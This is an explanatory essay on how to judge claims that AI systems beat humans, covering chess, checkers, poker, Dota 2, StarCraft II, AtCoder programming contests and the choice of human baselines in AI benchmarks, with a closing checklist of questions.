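IBM's *Deep Blue* calls the 3.5–2.5 score a "resounding victory", but the margin was one game. If we ignore the draws and start with no opinion, Deep Blue's two wins and one loss make it 69% likely that it was the stronger player. The same calculation gave 89% for AlphaGo against Lee Sedol.

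Schaeffer and Plaat did not think that a computer was now better than the best humans. They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and he had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. They also pointed out that IBM had bought the right to play him, whereas a human challenger would first have had to beat other leading grandmasters. A player with a different style, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given Deep Blue trouble.

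Kasparov was also badly prepared, which was partly his own fault. He refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs, and he chose openings that he seldom played. But he also knew little about the new version. He later asked for a ten-game rematch, with the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance, but IBM retired the machine instead.

Chinook's team had done more to hide its plans from its opponent. It hid its new opening moves in the tournaments before the 1994 match and changed the program's style of play just before the match began, so much of Tinsley's study was probably wasted.

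### Poker

Luck decides so many poker hands that a match needs thousands of them to compare the players' skill. In 2015 a team of professionals beat a program called Claudico, but even 80,000 hands were not enough to show clearly which side was better.

DeepStack plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with no fixed limit on bets. The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries as opponents, and the researchers asked each to play 3,000 games in four weeks. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. Professionals consider a lead of 50 sizable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

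The researchers also used a method that estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. This cut the standard deviation by 85%, according to *DeepStack* (2017). Because precision improves with the square root of the number of games, 3,000 games gave about as much precision as 130,000 would have without the method.

DeepStack won by 486 units a game overall and by 394 against the 11 players who finished. Ten of those 11 lost by a statistically significant margin, and the best of them lost by 70, which could have been chance. If the finishers played 33,000 of the 44,852 games, the 22 who dropped out lost about 740 a game, roughly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Only the top three players won prizes, so anyone who was losing badly had little reason to continue or to concentrate. The win over the finishers is therefore better evidence of DeepStack's strength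 than the win over all 33.

The researchers also looked for DeepStack's worst case, with a technique that uses a program's probabilities for each action to search for ways to exploit it. The technique won between 3,302 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per game against three earlier programs, but nothing against DeepStack. A stronger search might have found a weakness, as one did in KataGo.

The professionals who played DeepStack were not necessarily the best at two-player poker. A few weeks later, in January 2017, the program Libratus beat a team of four specialists in that game. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University had developed Libratus independently of DeepStack, so the short time between the matches doesn't measure how fast either program improved.

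### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is a video game played between two teams of five. OpenAI's program for it, OpenAI Five, failed to beat professionals in 2018 even at a cut-down version, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match.

The game was still a reduced version of Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program supported 17 of the 117 heroes. A team can choose five heroes from 17 in 6,188 ways, compared with about 168 million ways from 117. Choosing heroes is part of the skill, so OG could not use much of what it knew.

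A team only as strong as OG would beat it 2–0 a quarter of the time. OpenAI wanted to know whether creative opponents could exploit the program consistently, so it then let the public play it for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once. OpenAI counted games that people abandoned as wins, and without them the figure is 99.0%, though most of these opponents were presumably far weaker than OG.

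Berner and colleagues write that AlphaGo defeated "the world champion at Go" in 2016, but Lee Sedol, unlike OG, was not a reigning champion.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player commands hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's program for it, AlphaStar, beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in games recorded before DeepMind showed them in January 2019. DeepMind (2019) later called the players "two of the world's top players", but neither had been world champion, and TLO was playing Protoss, one of the game's three sides, which he did not specialize in.

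The versions that won those ten games could in effect view the whole map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* describes how MaNa then beat a new version with a human-like view in a live game. One game against a new version can't show that the camera made the difference. Still, the program won 10–0 under conditions that favored it.

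DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and stricter limits on how often it could act, and had it play all three races. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). Unlike a match result, this ranking rests on games against many people, so one opponent's bad day hardly matters, but it leaves one player in 500 above the program. DeepMind never staged a formal match against the top-ranked player, so AlphaStar stopped at about the stage AlphaGo had reached after beating Fan Hui.

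### Programming contests

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests all year and holds a final in Tokyo. It gives 100 points for winning a contest, 75 for second place and so on down to one point for 30th, and invites the 12 people with the highest totals in each of two divisions. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers. In the heuristic division, competitors find the best solution they can to a problem that is too hard to solve perfectly.

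In 2025 an OpenAI model entered the heuristic final and led for most of the ten hours. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%. Dębiak said he was "barely alive" by the end. He had worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its Dota 2 paper.

Later an agent from the company Sakana AI won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest ahead of 804 people. AtCoder chooses its finalists by their combined results in such contests over a year.

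OpenAI entered and won both finals in 2026. The organizers had picked a heuristic problem they thought would suit humans, but Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the machine's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

In the algorithm final of AtCoder's 2026 World Tour Finals, OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no human solved problem C or E. The other three problems are worth 4,300 points in total, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, so the best human solved every problem that any human solved. A member of the OpenAI team said that the company's system six months earlier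 could not have solved most of these problems.

Beating twelve people at once is stronger evidence than beating one. A competitor exactly as good as each of the 12 finalists would come first about one time in 13 and win both finals about one time in 169. Second place in 2025 was much weaker evidence, since such a competitor would finish in the top two about 15% of the time.

### Human baselines in current tests

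In most tests of AI systems today, a model does a fixed set of tasks instead of playing an opponent. Researchers compare its score with a human baseline, the score of people who did the same tasks. They have to recruit these people themselves, and whom they recruit can greatly change the result.

The clearest demonstration comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies had mostly compared AI persuaders with ordinary online workers, but this one also included several kinds of skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about something unrelated.

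| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best workers from a tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

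The tournament had started with 1,154 workers, and the debaters included four world champions. The AI's lead fell by half when the humans were more skilled and better prepared. A study with only ordinary workers would have found the AI nearly three times as persuasive as people, and one with only the coached debaters would have found it about 1.4 times as persuasive. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

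Conditions mattered as much as the choice of people. The AI wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Which comparison is fairer depends on the question. The unrestricted version is more relevant to concerns about AI in real campaigns, because nobody will slow the AI down there.

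The canvassers did worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because they usually talk to people rather than type. They also raised less than the AI when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Donations rose by about 21 pence per person after a chat with the AI and by 7 pence after one with a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

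Other researchers compare machines with ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the machine. This suits its purpose of finding out whether a system has the abilities that people in general have. The same sample would be a poor test of a Go program, because most of those adults would be beginners.

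TasteVal, a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, goes to the other extreme. Its developers hired 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks, paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them the same computing budget and time as the machine. At least two experts attempt each task, and the better attempt becomes the baseline (*TasteVal*, 2026), so the difficulty of beating it depends on the number of experts as well as their skill. An AI system exactly as good as each expert would beat the better of two only a third of the time, and the best of five only a sixth of the time.

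Many benchmark reports leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images, among other things. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants. Time limits can affect results a great deal, as they may have in AlphaGo's slow and fast games against Fan Hui.

A reporting standard already exists for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found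 many of the recommended details in only some of the reports and a few in none.

### Questions to ask about a machine's win

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

1. Who was the human? The olympiad is for secondary-school students, so the system beat the best teenager there. The adults in the AtCoder final are a harder test.
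2. How did the human rank, and among how many? The previous year's olympiad had 330 contestants, whom their countries had selected from many more. First place in that group means much more than first place in a class, but the group leaves out everyone who has finished school.
3. What were the conditions? Ginsburg states that the system had the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants. It also generated and tested many different solutions and improved them in rounds, which one person can do only slowly.
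4. How many games were there? This was one contest with a lead of 37 points. A second contest with new problems would show how much of the lead was luck.
5. Could the human prepare for this opponent? Here it hardly matters, because contestants solve problems and don't play against each other. In checkers, chess and Go it matters a great deal.
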